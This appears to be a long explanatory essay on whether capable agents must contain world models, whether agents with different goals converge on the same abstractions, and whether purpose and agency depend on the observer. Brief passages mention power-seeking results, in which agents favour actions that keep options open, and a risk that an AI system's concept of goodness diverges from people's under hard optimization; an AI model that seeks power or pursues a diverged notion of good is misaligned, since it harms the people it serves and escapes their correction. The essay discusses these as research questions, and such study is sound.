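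The goals make the theorem less surprising. The robot's first turn amounts to an estimate of how often the button works, and its remaining moves only take it back to the button. An agent that gets many such estimates right must have the information somewhere. Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at the world instead of storing a description of it. But their goals make the agent commit before it can look. When an agent can correct its mistakes as it goes, Brooks's approach may work well, and the theorem gives less reason to expect a detailed model.

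### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Several results from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing.

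Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that are enough to recover the model. Suppose the robot can bet either that the button will work on the first press or that it will fail several times in a row. If the button works with probability P = 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343 and that of four is 0.240. The best robot therefore bets on three failures over a first-press success, but prefers the success when the alternative is four failures. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

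The result holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent uses all of its knowledge to choose its first move. The goals also refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

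Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from average performance and replaces the long goals with bets on future observations. Suppose an agent should expect rain with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, though both end in the same observation. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it has to bet the same way after each, and averaged over the two it wins half the time, however it bets. An agent that remembered the difference would win 80 per cent of the time, so the forgetful agent falls 37.5 per cent short of the achievable success rate. Any agent with a smaller shortfall must remember something that separates the two histories.

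Bets at even odds show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. To recover the probability, Nayebi compares each bet with a series of lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the typical error is at most 0.05. Similarly, in Wentworth's repair, the note has to contain the exact forecast only because the odds can vary.

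An agent may also have to work out which of several environments it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that its memory must distinguish two environments if they require different actions at the same point. For example, the exit may be to the left of a junction in one building and to the right of an identical junction in another. Suppose every good route passes the junction, a wrong turn reduces utility by one unit, and the agent loses at most 0.1 units on average in each building. Ignoring discounting, someone who saw only the agent's memory at the junction could then identify the building at least 90 per cent of the time.

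The agent may treat two different buildings as one if they require the same actions, as in the goal-relative accounts of abstraction. To recover how a building works from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that probe each possible next step and assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve those goals.

Extraction can also go wrong when nobody knows which goals the agent is good at. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is bad at a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which it would look competent at them. Someone who assumed the agent was competent might recover that false model.

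### Thermostats and natural selection

A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature, so it is a good regulator in the ordinary sense. But we can learn almost nothing about the room from its policy, because the rule "heat when the reading is below the dial setting" is the same in a cottage and in a concert hall, however fast each cools. The thermostat doesn't meet the conditions of the world-model theorem. Its dial allows many goals, but it responds only to the current reading and never has to choose between two long courses of action.

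In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that does apply to thermostats, using a different definition of what it means to have a model. An observer first decides which combined states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the combined state stays good forever from some starting point. The observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in. Virgo and colleagues show that the agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs stay consistent with its actions and sensor readings, and always imply that the combined state is good.

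For example, suppose a thermostat remembers only whether the heater is on. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. Once the room has settled into this cycle, we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and the new belief is correct.

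The thermostat stores 1 bit, and the observer supplies the rest of the model, including how fast the room warms. If the thermostat would also work in another house, then under the theorem it counts as having a model of that house too. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Because their theorem covers all good regulators, it can't show that a regulator has compressed anything.

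Similar doubts apply to simple organisms. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth observes that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its world and making decisions, but their own models of the bacterium are simple dynamical ones.

Natural selection is a harder case because its products are impressive. It steers populations towards organisms that survive and reproduce, but nobody can give it a new goal and observe what it does first. Each generation's success depends on present conditions, so selection resembles the agents that care only about the next step. When the climate changes, selection adapts the population only after some organisms have died and others have reproduced, whereas Richens and Everitt require a suitable policy to be chosen in advance.

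Natural selection can produce competent organisms without a model, though it needs a great many trials, and some of the organisms it produces do predict what will happen next. A gene pool contains information about past environments. An engineer could learn something about the density of air from the shape of a bird's wing, for example, but selection doesn't use the wing to predict how air will behave.

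### A lookup table and a limit on memory

The proof of the world-model theorem also works for an agent that is a huge lookup table, with a move for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. Somebody can recover the model by querying the table enough times, even if no part of the table represents a transition probability.

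The memory theorems similarly allow an agent to record its entire history. Such an agent can distinguish any two histories, so it meets Nayebi's condition without summarizing anything. To rule out surplus detail, Nayebi has to assume separately that the memory is minimal.

A limit on storage can lead an agent to store a model of the world that would otherwise only be recoverable from its choices. Suppose a world has 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent faces the either-or goals with 50 attempts each. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and r can take 50 values from 0 to 49, so a table of the best first move for each transition and each r takes 100,000 bits. But for each transition, the 50 moves are always a run of right turns followed by a run of left turns. Recording only where the switch occurs takes log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits per transition, or about 11,300 bits in total. Dividing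 the position of the switch by 50 gives an estimate of the transition's probability, so compressing the table produces a model of the world.

An agent with only 20,000 bits of storage couldn't keep the full table and would have to exploit this regularity. It might still store the 2,000 numbers in a tangled form, like the questionnaire answers that the clerk combined into a single number. A memory limit favours short descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can easily find a single transition's probability inside the agent.

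Compression can also be a reason not to use a model, because a table of moves can be shorter. If the agent only has to reach one state, a table with one move per state takes 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. Tables for all 20 such goals take about 930 bits, still far less than the model. The model is shorter only when the agent faces many more goals, or goals that depend on the probabilities in more complicated ways. A limit on thinking time also favours tables, since looking up a move is usually faster than planning one.

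The theorems therefore imply that an agent that does well at a wide range of long goals must have acquired accurate information about how its world responds to its actions. If it also has too little memory to store each answer separately, it must compress that information. An agent with a few fixed goals, plenty of memory or constant feedback may not need to compress the world into a model.

### What would settle the question

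A decisive theorem would cover agents with limited memory and computing time that pursue ordinary goals, such as delivering parcels, instead of goals designed to test one probability at a time. It would show that in every such agent that performs well, a simple procedure can read the transition probabilities directly from the internal state, and that the agent's choices depend on them. The procedure would have to be much simpler than querying the agent about thousands of goals, since querying also works on a lookup table. None of the theorems above meets all these conditions. A compact, fast and general agent for which no such procedure existed would refute the claim.

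An experiment could train agents with different amounts of memory until they performed equally well on the same goals. Researchers would then find each agent's internal estimate of one transition, such as the chance that a certain door opens, and change it. If the agent has a stored model, that change should alter every plan that involves the door, including plans for goals the researchers didn't use to find the estimate. If the agent uses a lookup table instead, they would have to change each affected entry separately.

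Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. This is a good reason not to assume that agents will pass, but the test can still be run, and a lookup table would fail it. If agents with equal performance began to pass as their memory shrank, the result would support the view that memory limits produce models. If small agents performed well but still failed the test, this would show that a general agent can compress what it knows about the world without storing it as a model.

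## Do agents with different goals arrive at the same abstractions?

Suppose two agents live in the same world with equally limited memory, and one wants to grow vegetables while the other wants to sail. Goal-relative accounts of abstraction imply that they should keep different information, because goals determine what is worth keeping, while Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that they should keep much the same information, because the world's structure determines it. People's abstractions seem to overlap only partly. *Convergence of abstractions*, a statement of one research programme's open questions, observes that people share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a particular case. It asks when such differences are errors and when they come from different goals.

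The two views make different predictions only for agents that can't remember everything and whose goals depend on different facts, so useful evidence has to come from such agents. An agent with plenty of memory can remember everything, whatever its goals. And if gardening and sailing both depended on the wind, both views would predict that a gardening agent and a sailing agent would keep track of it.

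### When one source of information is better for every decision

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. His condition is that someone with the better source can imitate the worse one by adding random noise, without looking at the world again, which economists call garbling.

Suppose that, on both rainy and dry days, one forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time and another is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reverses the better forecast at random one time in eight will be right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80 per cent of the time. Anyone with the better forecast can therefore do anything they could do with the worse one, so nobody has a reason to prefer the worse one, whatever they want to use it for.

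*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on sources A and B:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every strategy that is possible with B is also possible with A.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with A, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose.

Most of the proof is short. If B is a garbling of A, someone with A can do the garbling and then follow any strategy designed for B. Conversely, repeating B's report is one strategy possible with B. If it is also possible with A, then B is a garbling of A.

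The harder step is to show that if B allows a strategy that A does not, some agent will prefer B. The strategies possible with A form a convex set, because an agent can mix any two of them by tossing a coin. A flat surface therefore separates this set from the extra strategy. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the numbers that define the surface to construct a decision problem in which an agent earns more with B than with A.

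Often neither source's signals can be reproduced from the other's. Suppose half of all days are stormy. A cautious alarm rings before every storm but also on half of the calm days, while a quiet alarm never rings on a calm day but misses half of the storms. Each provides 0.31 bits about the weather. A captain who earns 1 from a calm trip and loses 10 in a storm averages 0.25 a day with the cautious alarm and nothing with the quiet one, because the risk of a storm is too high to sail even when the quiet alarm is silent. A captain who earns 10 from a calm trip and loses 1 in a storm averages 4.5 with the cautious alarm and 4.75 with the quiet one. Even if one alarm provided more bits, it wouldn't be better for everyone unless the other's signals could be reproduced from it.

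Garbling a noiseless summary means merging groups of states. A report of both rain and wind is at least as good for everyone as a report of rain alone. But two different summaries with the same number of groups can't be ranked this way, because neither can be made by merging groups of the other. So with a fixed amount of memory, Blackwell's theorem gives no summary that is best for every possible goal.

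### Different goals with the same bottleneck

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, looks for extra conditions that would produce agreement. In its set-up, an agent observes the state of the world, writes a message, and then chooses an action knowing only the message. The agent's utility depends on the state and the action. It always uses the best policy for its message, but there are too few possible messages for it to pick the best action in every state. Agreement here means that different utility functions favour the same way of writing messages.

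If utility can depend on the state and action in any way, an agent's goal determines which abstraction is best. For any division of the states into groups, some utility function makes it the only best division of that size, as long as there are enough actions. One such function rewards the agent for naming the group that contains the current state.

Agents with different goals can arrive at the same abstractions when they share a world with fixed laws and care only about outcomes. One of the post's examples works like a hypothetical vending machine that displays a letter from A to D and a number from 1 to 5 each day, with all 20 combinations equally likely. Someone who types the day's number and the name of any prize always gets that prize. Typing the letter instead of the number also works, but fails one time in a hundred. One person sees the display and has to send a signal to another person,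 who does the typing.

| Signals available | Chance of the prize if the signal gives the letter | Chance of the prize if the signal gives the number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

With four signals, every agent should pass on the letter, and with five, every agent should pass on the number, whichever prize it wants. Agents whose capacities differ slightly can therefore keep unrelated information even if they have the same goal, since the letter reveals nothing about the number. So proving that goals don't matter would not be enough to show that a person and a more capable AI system share abstractions.

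In another of the post's examples, the agents diverge only when they get a fifth signal. The display shows one of ten numbers alongside the letter, and each number matches a prize. Typing the letter alone still works 99 per cent of the time. Typing the letter and number together always works, but only for the prize with that number. With four signals, everyone should again pass on the letter. With a fifth, someone who wants prize 3 will use it for a day when the display shows a 3, and someone who wants prize 7 for a day when it shows a 7. But extra signals can raise anyone's chances from 99 per cent to at most 99.1 per cent, so the agents still agree on nearly everything that matters to them.

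The post also covers summaries that are better for most goals but not all. Counting how many utility functions rank one summary above another can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The post instead averages expected utility over distributions of goals that treat the outcomes alike. Suppose one summary lets an agent obtain any of prizes 1 to 3, and another lets it obtain only prize 4 or 5. The first is at least as good on average, although an agent that wants prize 5 would do better with the second. This resembles earlier results on power-seeking, in which agents tend to prefer actions that keep more options open, across many different goals.

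These results describe a kind of world in which agents with different goals would arrive at the same abstractions, but they don't show that our world is like that. *Natural Abstraction* notes that its model treats states as an unstructured list, so it can't express Wentworth's idea of information that is relevant far away. The model also doesn't account for the amount of computation required. The natural latent theorems do include structure, but they don't establish which latents a learner will store.

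### Convergence in trained networks

Most of the experimental evidence comes from neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

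Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the k other inputs with the closest representations in each network, then calculate the proportion of neighbours the two networks share. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions. They use k = 10 and, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a test set of 1,024 pairs. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance.

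Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models' representations varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

The models had different objectives, but the successful ones were all suited to many tasks. Huh and colleagues give this as one reason for the convergence, because fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few. The goal-relative view also predicts this. In the earlier weather example, anyone who has to make enough different decisions needs the full description. Two generalists could therefore converge because their goals overlap so much.

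Two findings in the paper suggest that narrower goals make a difference. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, had more overlap with language models than other vision models did, but the overlap fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet, where the task is to assign images to fixed categories. The other comes from an earlier experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the first layers of one vision network to the later layers of another. A network trained on ImageNet was compatible with one trained to recognize places, but their early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones, which are closer to the labels each network produces.

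### Corrections to the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity without being more alike. Some measures give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the length of their representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match is likely to be higher for the deeper pair by chance alone.

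To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that images went with the wrong captions, then repeated the calculation, including the choice of the best layers, many times. They counted only similarity that exceeded what shuffled data would normally produce. Most of the convergence in global measures, which compare all the inputs at once, then disappeared. The networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

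That overlap also depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* increased it from 1,024 pairs to a million, keeping k at 10, and found that better language models had a less clear advantage in matching vision models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the same study found stable overlap when k grew in proportion to the test set, which means nearly 10,000 neighbours for a million pairs. The networks therefore seem to place an input in the same general neighbourhood but give it different closest neighbours. For example, two networks might both place a photograph of a spaniel among the dogs but differ in which ten dogs they place closest to it.

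This pattern would make sense if broad distinctions served nearly every goal and fine ones served only some. But a caption like "a dog in a park" also has too little information to identify the ten most similar dogs, whatever the model's goal. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that more capable new models still align better across vision and language, provided the captions are clean and informative. Even so, they align much less across the two modalities than two models of the same modality do.

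A theoretical result explains some of the convergence between models that share a goal. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) considers models that learn from pairs of related inputs. If images and text depict the same world, and the image pairs and text pairs relate the same states of that world, the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates. The paper proves that their solutions then differ by at most a rotation. In its experiments, a text encoder trained this way aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size did, which suggests that the training objective matters a great deal. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the effects of actions, but these models also share the goal of prediction.

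### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes shared concepts to similar learning conditions. It compares these concepts to the similar shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but all needed to swim quickly without wasting energy. Squid live in the same water but look quite different, partly because they have no spine. By analogy, the post expects learners to develop similar concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures and try to do similar things, and when the problem has few good solutions.

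The most widespread of these pressures is the need to limit computation, which favours compression. An exact physical description of an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but its position and momentum are often enough. The post therefore predicts that aliens will discover arithmetic, and that they will have a concept of solid objects if they live at a similar scale to ours. It predicts that they will share our concepts of chairs and money only if they study Earth or learn from human data.

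On this hypothesis, natural latents are one possible cause of convergence among several, and convergence alone doesn't show that an abstraction belongs to the world. Shared training data is another possible cause. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI employee's impression that nearly all large enough models converge to the same point if trained long enough on the same dataset. *An Ontology of Representations* objects to the stronger hypotheses on similar grounds, arguing that AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, recorded with human instruments and interpreted with human theories.

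Systems that have converged on similar concepts can still disagree about some inputs. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognize, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and making its white parts into snow. Both kinds of classifier were trained to label images, so the difference came from how they learned, not from their goals.

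The main risk discussed in the post is that the same could happen to moral concepts. An AI system's concept of goodness might match ours in ordinary cases but diverge when the system optimizes hard for it.

Several readers found the distinction between natural and convergent abstractions unclear. Wings evolved more than once because physics limits the ways to fly, so convergence and the structure of the world seem to be parts of the same phenomenon. Another reader argued that the pressures to predict well and save resources are nearly universal, and that a hypothesis requiring learners to share more than these would no longer be strong enough to be interesting. It is still unsettled whether agents with different goals all need to predict the same things. A thermostat needs to predict very little, and even a good forecaster with limited memory has to choose what to forecast.

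### A test with different goals

A better test would train agents from scratch in one environment, with different rewards and memory limits, then measure what information each agent retains. The two towns from the discussion of natural latents could serve as a small version. East and West share their morning and afternoon rain, and each has its own wind, so the full weather record contains 4 bits. Two agents, a sailor and a gardener, see the whole record but must act later from memory. The sailor's reward depends only on East's wind, and the gardener's only on the morning's rain.

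| Memory | If only goals matter | If the world's structure also matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | The sailor keeps East's wind and the gardener keeps the morning's rain | The same, unless the agents sacrifice reward |
| 2 bits | Each keeps what it needs, and the use of the spare bit varies between runs | Each keeps what it needs and tends to use the spare bit for rain, which both towns share |
| 4 bits | Both can keep everything | Both can keep everything |

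The middle row is the most informative. A well-trained sailor would not normally forget the wind to remember the rain, but if it consistently used spare memory for rain, something other than its reward would be influencing what it remembers. Researchers could check this by training a simple decoder to recover each fact from the agent's memory. They would have to compare only agents that perform equally well. They would need to include agents with the same reward but different random starting weights, to see how much memories vary by chance. If the agents were also trained to predict their observations, they would share a goal, so researchers should leave that training out or test it separately.

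The choice of rewards could still decide the result in advance. The sailor and the gardener need different facts by design, just as everyone who uses the vending machine needs the same ones. To avoid this, researchers could use many rewards and calculate how much the information needed for one overlaps with the information needed for another, which is feasible in a small world. If the agents' memories overlapped no more than the calculation predicted, their goals would be enough to explain the result. Consistent extra overlap would support a role for the world's structure. To learn how often goals conflict in practice, researchers would also need rewards that resemble real agents' goals.

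*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes an agent on a 3 by 3 grid that gets a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is always a good choice, so a representation fitted only to choosing actions can merge all nine squares. That representation is useless if the goal moves to the middle column, because the agent can no longer tell whether to go left or right. A representation that predicts rewards keeps the three columns separate and works for both goals. Learning to predict rewards can therefore lead agents with different goals to the same abstraction, even when learning only to choose actions would not.

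The experiment that comes closest to the proposed test is in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to reach the same goal in the same maze, and both solved it. Their networks were identical except for the output layers. One agent used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly.

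In the maze, DQN gave similar representations to positions that were equivalent by symmetry, while PPO gave similar representations to positions with the same best action. On a 2 by 2 grid, for example, the two squares next to the goal are equivalent by symmetry because each is one step away, but the best move is up from one and right from the other. Only 5 per cent of the pairs of maze positions with the same best action were also symmetric, so the two groupings overlapped little. A third method, which collects experience like PPO but learns values like DQN, produced the DQN pattern, so the difference seems to come from what the network has to learn.

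This counts against the idea that agents will organize information in the same way if they share a world, or even a world and a reward. But Halvagal and colleagues varied the learning method instead of the reward and didn't limit memory. They also measured which positions had similar representations, which can differ between two networks that hold the same information. Researchers could turn their experiment into the missing test by keeping the learning method fixed, moving the goal to different parts of the maze, and forcing each network to pass its information through a narrow layer.

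## Do purpose and agency belong to the system or to the observer?

Two people can watch the same robot in a maze and disagree about whether it wants anything. To settle this by comparing descriptions, they must agree on a language for the descriptions, what a reader already knows, and which parts of the scene count as the robot. These choices don't affect how the robot moves. Kumar hoped to find purpose in the arrangement of matter alone, so it matters how much the answer depends on these choices.

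### How a change of machine can reverse the answer

As in the earlier example of LISP and Java, a program written for one machine will run on another with an interpreter in front of it. If machine V needs an interpreter of c bits to run machine U's programs, and U needs one of d bits to run V's, then for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c and K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + d.

These constants limit only how much each description's length can change. One description may get up to c bits longer while a rival gets up to d bits shorter, so the gap between their lengths can change by up to c + d bits.

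Describing the robot on the 8 by 8 grid by its goal took 46 bits, 82 fewer than listing its moves. That calculation assumed a 40-bit planner. In a language with no convenient way to search for paths, the planner might take 140 bits. The goal description would then take 146 bits and the list of moves still 128, so including the goal would no longer shorten the description. The extra 100 bits are only about a dozen typed characters.

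More evidence can outweigh a shift like this. On a 16 by 16 grid, the list of moves takes 512 bits and the goal description 48, so the saving is 364 bits even with the longer planner. But watching for longer doesn't help to distinguish "agent" from "device with a planner inside", because both descriptions contain a planner. As in the test by Orseau and colleagues, the difference in their lengths stays about as small as the shifts that a change of machine can cause.

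### Machines that make AIXI misbehave

If a predictor weights programs by their length, changing the machine used to measure that length adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI, the idealized agent that uses the same weights to choose actions. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently.

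Their main construction starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They design a machine that has a short program for a threatening world, which gives the agent zero reward forever once it does anything else. Until then, this world behaves like a normal one, so the agent's experience can't count as evidence against the threat.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Leike and Hutter's parameter ε is 0.01. The threatening world then keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent, so AIXI values any action other than doing nothing at less than 0.01. It will do nothing as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01 on average, even if another action would earn 1 at every step. Ordinary programs need only about 7 extra bits on this machine, because −log₂ 0.01 is about 6.6. A shift far smaller than 82 bits can thus make an ideal agent do nothing.

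In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the same method can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. A version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward still does well at this task, since later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Every program on it begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, so no action seems to lead to better results than any other. This works only for a fixed lifetime, and each step of that lifetime adds a bit to every program.

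These results also apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments by program length. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

One reply is to look for a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily others can simulate them, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from a trusted one. Somebody must still choose the trusted machine, and the test may not exclude the threatening world, because one interpreter takes 7 bits and the other needn't be long if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement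 Learning* (2016) lists another bad machine on which ordinary programs need no extra bits.

A different remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. But to do this, it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, because even the best possible performance there is poor.

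Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes observer-dependence to the separation of software from the hardware that interprets it. He treats the agent as part of its environment and replaces the shortest rule that fits the examples with the "weakest", meaning the one that permits the most ways of completing a situation. A rule's weakness depends on what it does, however it is written. But counting the ways requires a finite vocabulary of facts. Adding ten facts that fit one rule and contradict another can multiply the first rule's count by up to 1,024 and leave the other's unchanged. Bennett's results hold for a fixed vocabulary, so an observer still has to choose the vocabulary. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and claims that all behaviours are equally complex without an interpreter.

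### What the observer already knows

In the last part of the *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Kumar has a different worry, that compressibility might be too objective. Petersen asks whether a hammer gains a new function if its owner uses it only as a doorstop. He leans towards saying that this depends on people's intentions, while Kumar thinks the hammer could always function as a doorstop. Kumar wants an account that allows for this ambiguity but also for its limits, since a hammer can't help someone stay afloat. He suggests that several programs with different goals might be about equally short, and doubts that the choice of machine could account for all the detail.

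Wentworth answered that a description of a hammer is normally part of a much larger model of the world. What matters is how many bits a goal saves for someone who already has the rest of the model. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity expresses this. Let x be the hammer's shape, B the observer's background knowledge and G a goal:

saving = L(x | B) − [K(G | B) + K(x | G, B)]

L(x | B) is the length of the shortest description that mentions no goal. The bracketed terms are the bits needed to state the goal and then fill in the details it does not specify. The table uses invented numbers for a carpenter and for a visitor who knows about doors but has never seen a nail.

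| Observer and goal | Bits without a goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits for remaining details | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, "for driving nails" | 200 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Visitor, "for driving nails" | 200 | 160 | 90 | −50 |
| Either, "for holding doors open" | 200 | 10 | 195 | −5 |

The carpenter and the visitor can both be right. Mentioning nails makes the hammer easier to describe for someone who knows about nails, but not for someone who doesn't. Neither number is a matter of opinion. If the visitor claimed to save 100 bits, the carpenter could show that this was false. They can also convert one description into the other. In general,

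K(x | B) ≤ K(x | B′) + K(B′ | B) + a constant,

so two observers' description lengths differ by no more than it takes to explain to one what the other knows. Here it takes 150 bits to explain nails, which accounts for the whole difference between the carpenter's 100-bit description and the visitor's 250-bit one.

A hammer's use as a doorstop explains little about its shape, because almost any heavy object would do. Demski makes a similar point in a comment, insisting that a hammer is not a doorstop and doubting that anything has a purpose apart from its context. But a description of how the household uses the hammer could well be shorter if it mentions that the hammer holds the door open. The same hammer can therefore have several functions, even among people with the same background knowledge, because they are describing different facts about it.

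An observer can't create a purpose just by having a short name for it. Suppose a family believes in ghosts and can state "for frightening ghosts" in only 5 bits. That short name saves no bits unless it also shortens the description of the hammer's shape. If the family has a tradition that ghost-frighteners look exactly like hammers, they can already describe the shape by citing the tradition, so the goal again saves little. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the hammer would need no further description of it, so no goal could save any bits.

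Kumar welcomed Wentworth's answer because it provides an objective measure of which patterns are real, given a subjective starting point such as a mind, a culture or an evolutionary history. On Petersen's account, a function is less objective than a fact that holds from every point of view, but a thing doesn't have a function merely because somebody thinks so. The goal has to compress the thing, whether or not anyone has noticed. Another reader explained that the dependence on background knowledge is easy to miss because people build their own model of the world into a concept, which then seems to describe the thing alone.

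### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame. They argue that a choice underlies each of the four properties Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009: an agent is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.

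To judge individuality, somebody has to decide where the agent ends. A stick may count as part of the person using it, and a learning program may or may not include its random-number generator. For a clearer case, suppose each cell in the grid robot's world has an arrow, and the robot moves where the arrow points. The robot alone can be described in perhaps a dozen bits, and mentioning a goal would make the description longer. The robot and the arrows together follow the same policy as the original robot, so mentioning the target cell shortens their description by 82 bits.

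Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. A wrecking ball and its operator cause a wall to fall, whereas a bird flapping its wings seems to cause its own movement. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents, which can find an agent or none depending on the model's variables. But leaving the wrecking ball out of a model seems more like missing a relevant fact than choosing a different frame.

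Goals raise the hardest problem, because any behaviour can be treated as the pursuit of something. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful explanations. Requiring a goal to save bits when describing the system's behaviour excludes the zero reward, which predicts nothing, but sets no minimum saving.

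Anyone can test how a thermostat interacts with a room, but in the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, the observer supplies the good states. An engineer might take them from a specification, and a biologist might base them on a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. A thermostat is adaptive if switching the heater on and off is enough, but not if the rule for switching has to change.

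### Relative like velocity, or arbitrary?

A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone can convert one figure into the other and everyone agrees how quickly she is approaching another passenger.

Some parts of agency work similarly. A model of the robot and the signs determines what each does alone and what they do together, so people who draw the boundary differently needn't disagree about any fact. The two standards of adaptivity correspond to different questions about a thermostat, and one person can answer both. Converting between machines or between bodies of background knowledge gives limits instead of exact values. No comparable rule exists for converting between standards of what counts as a meaningful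 goal.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they don't show that every choice is equally good. They acknowledge that they haven't defined frames mathematically or proved their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Reasonable frames could also give different answers about whether some systems have agency, yet all give the same answer about a bird.

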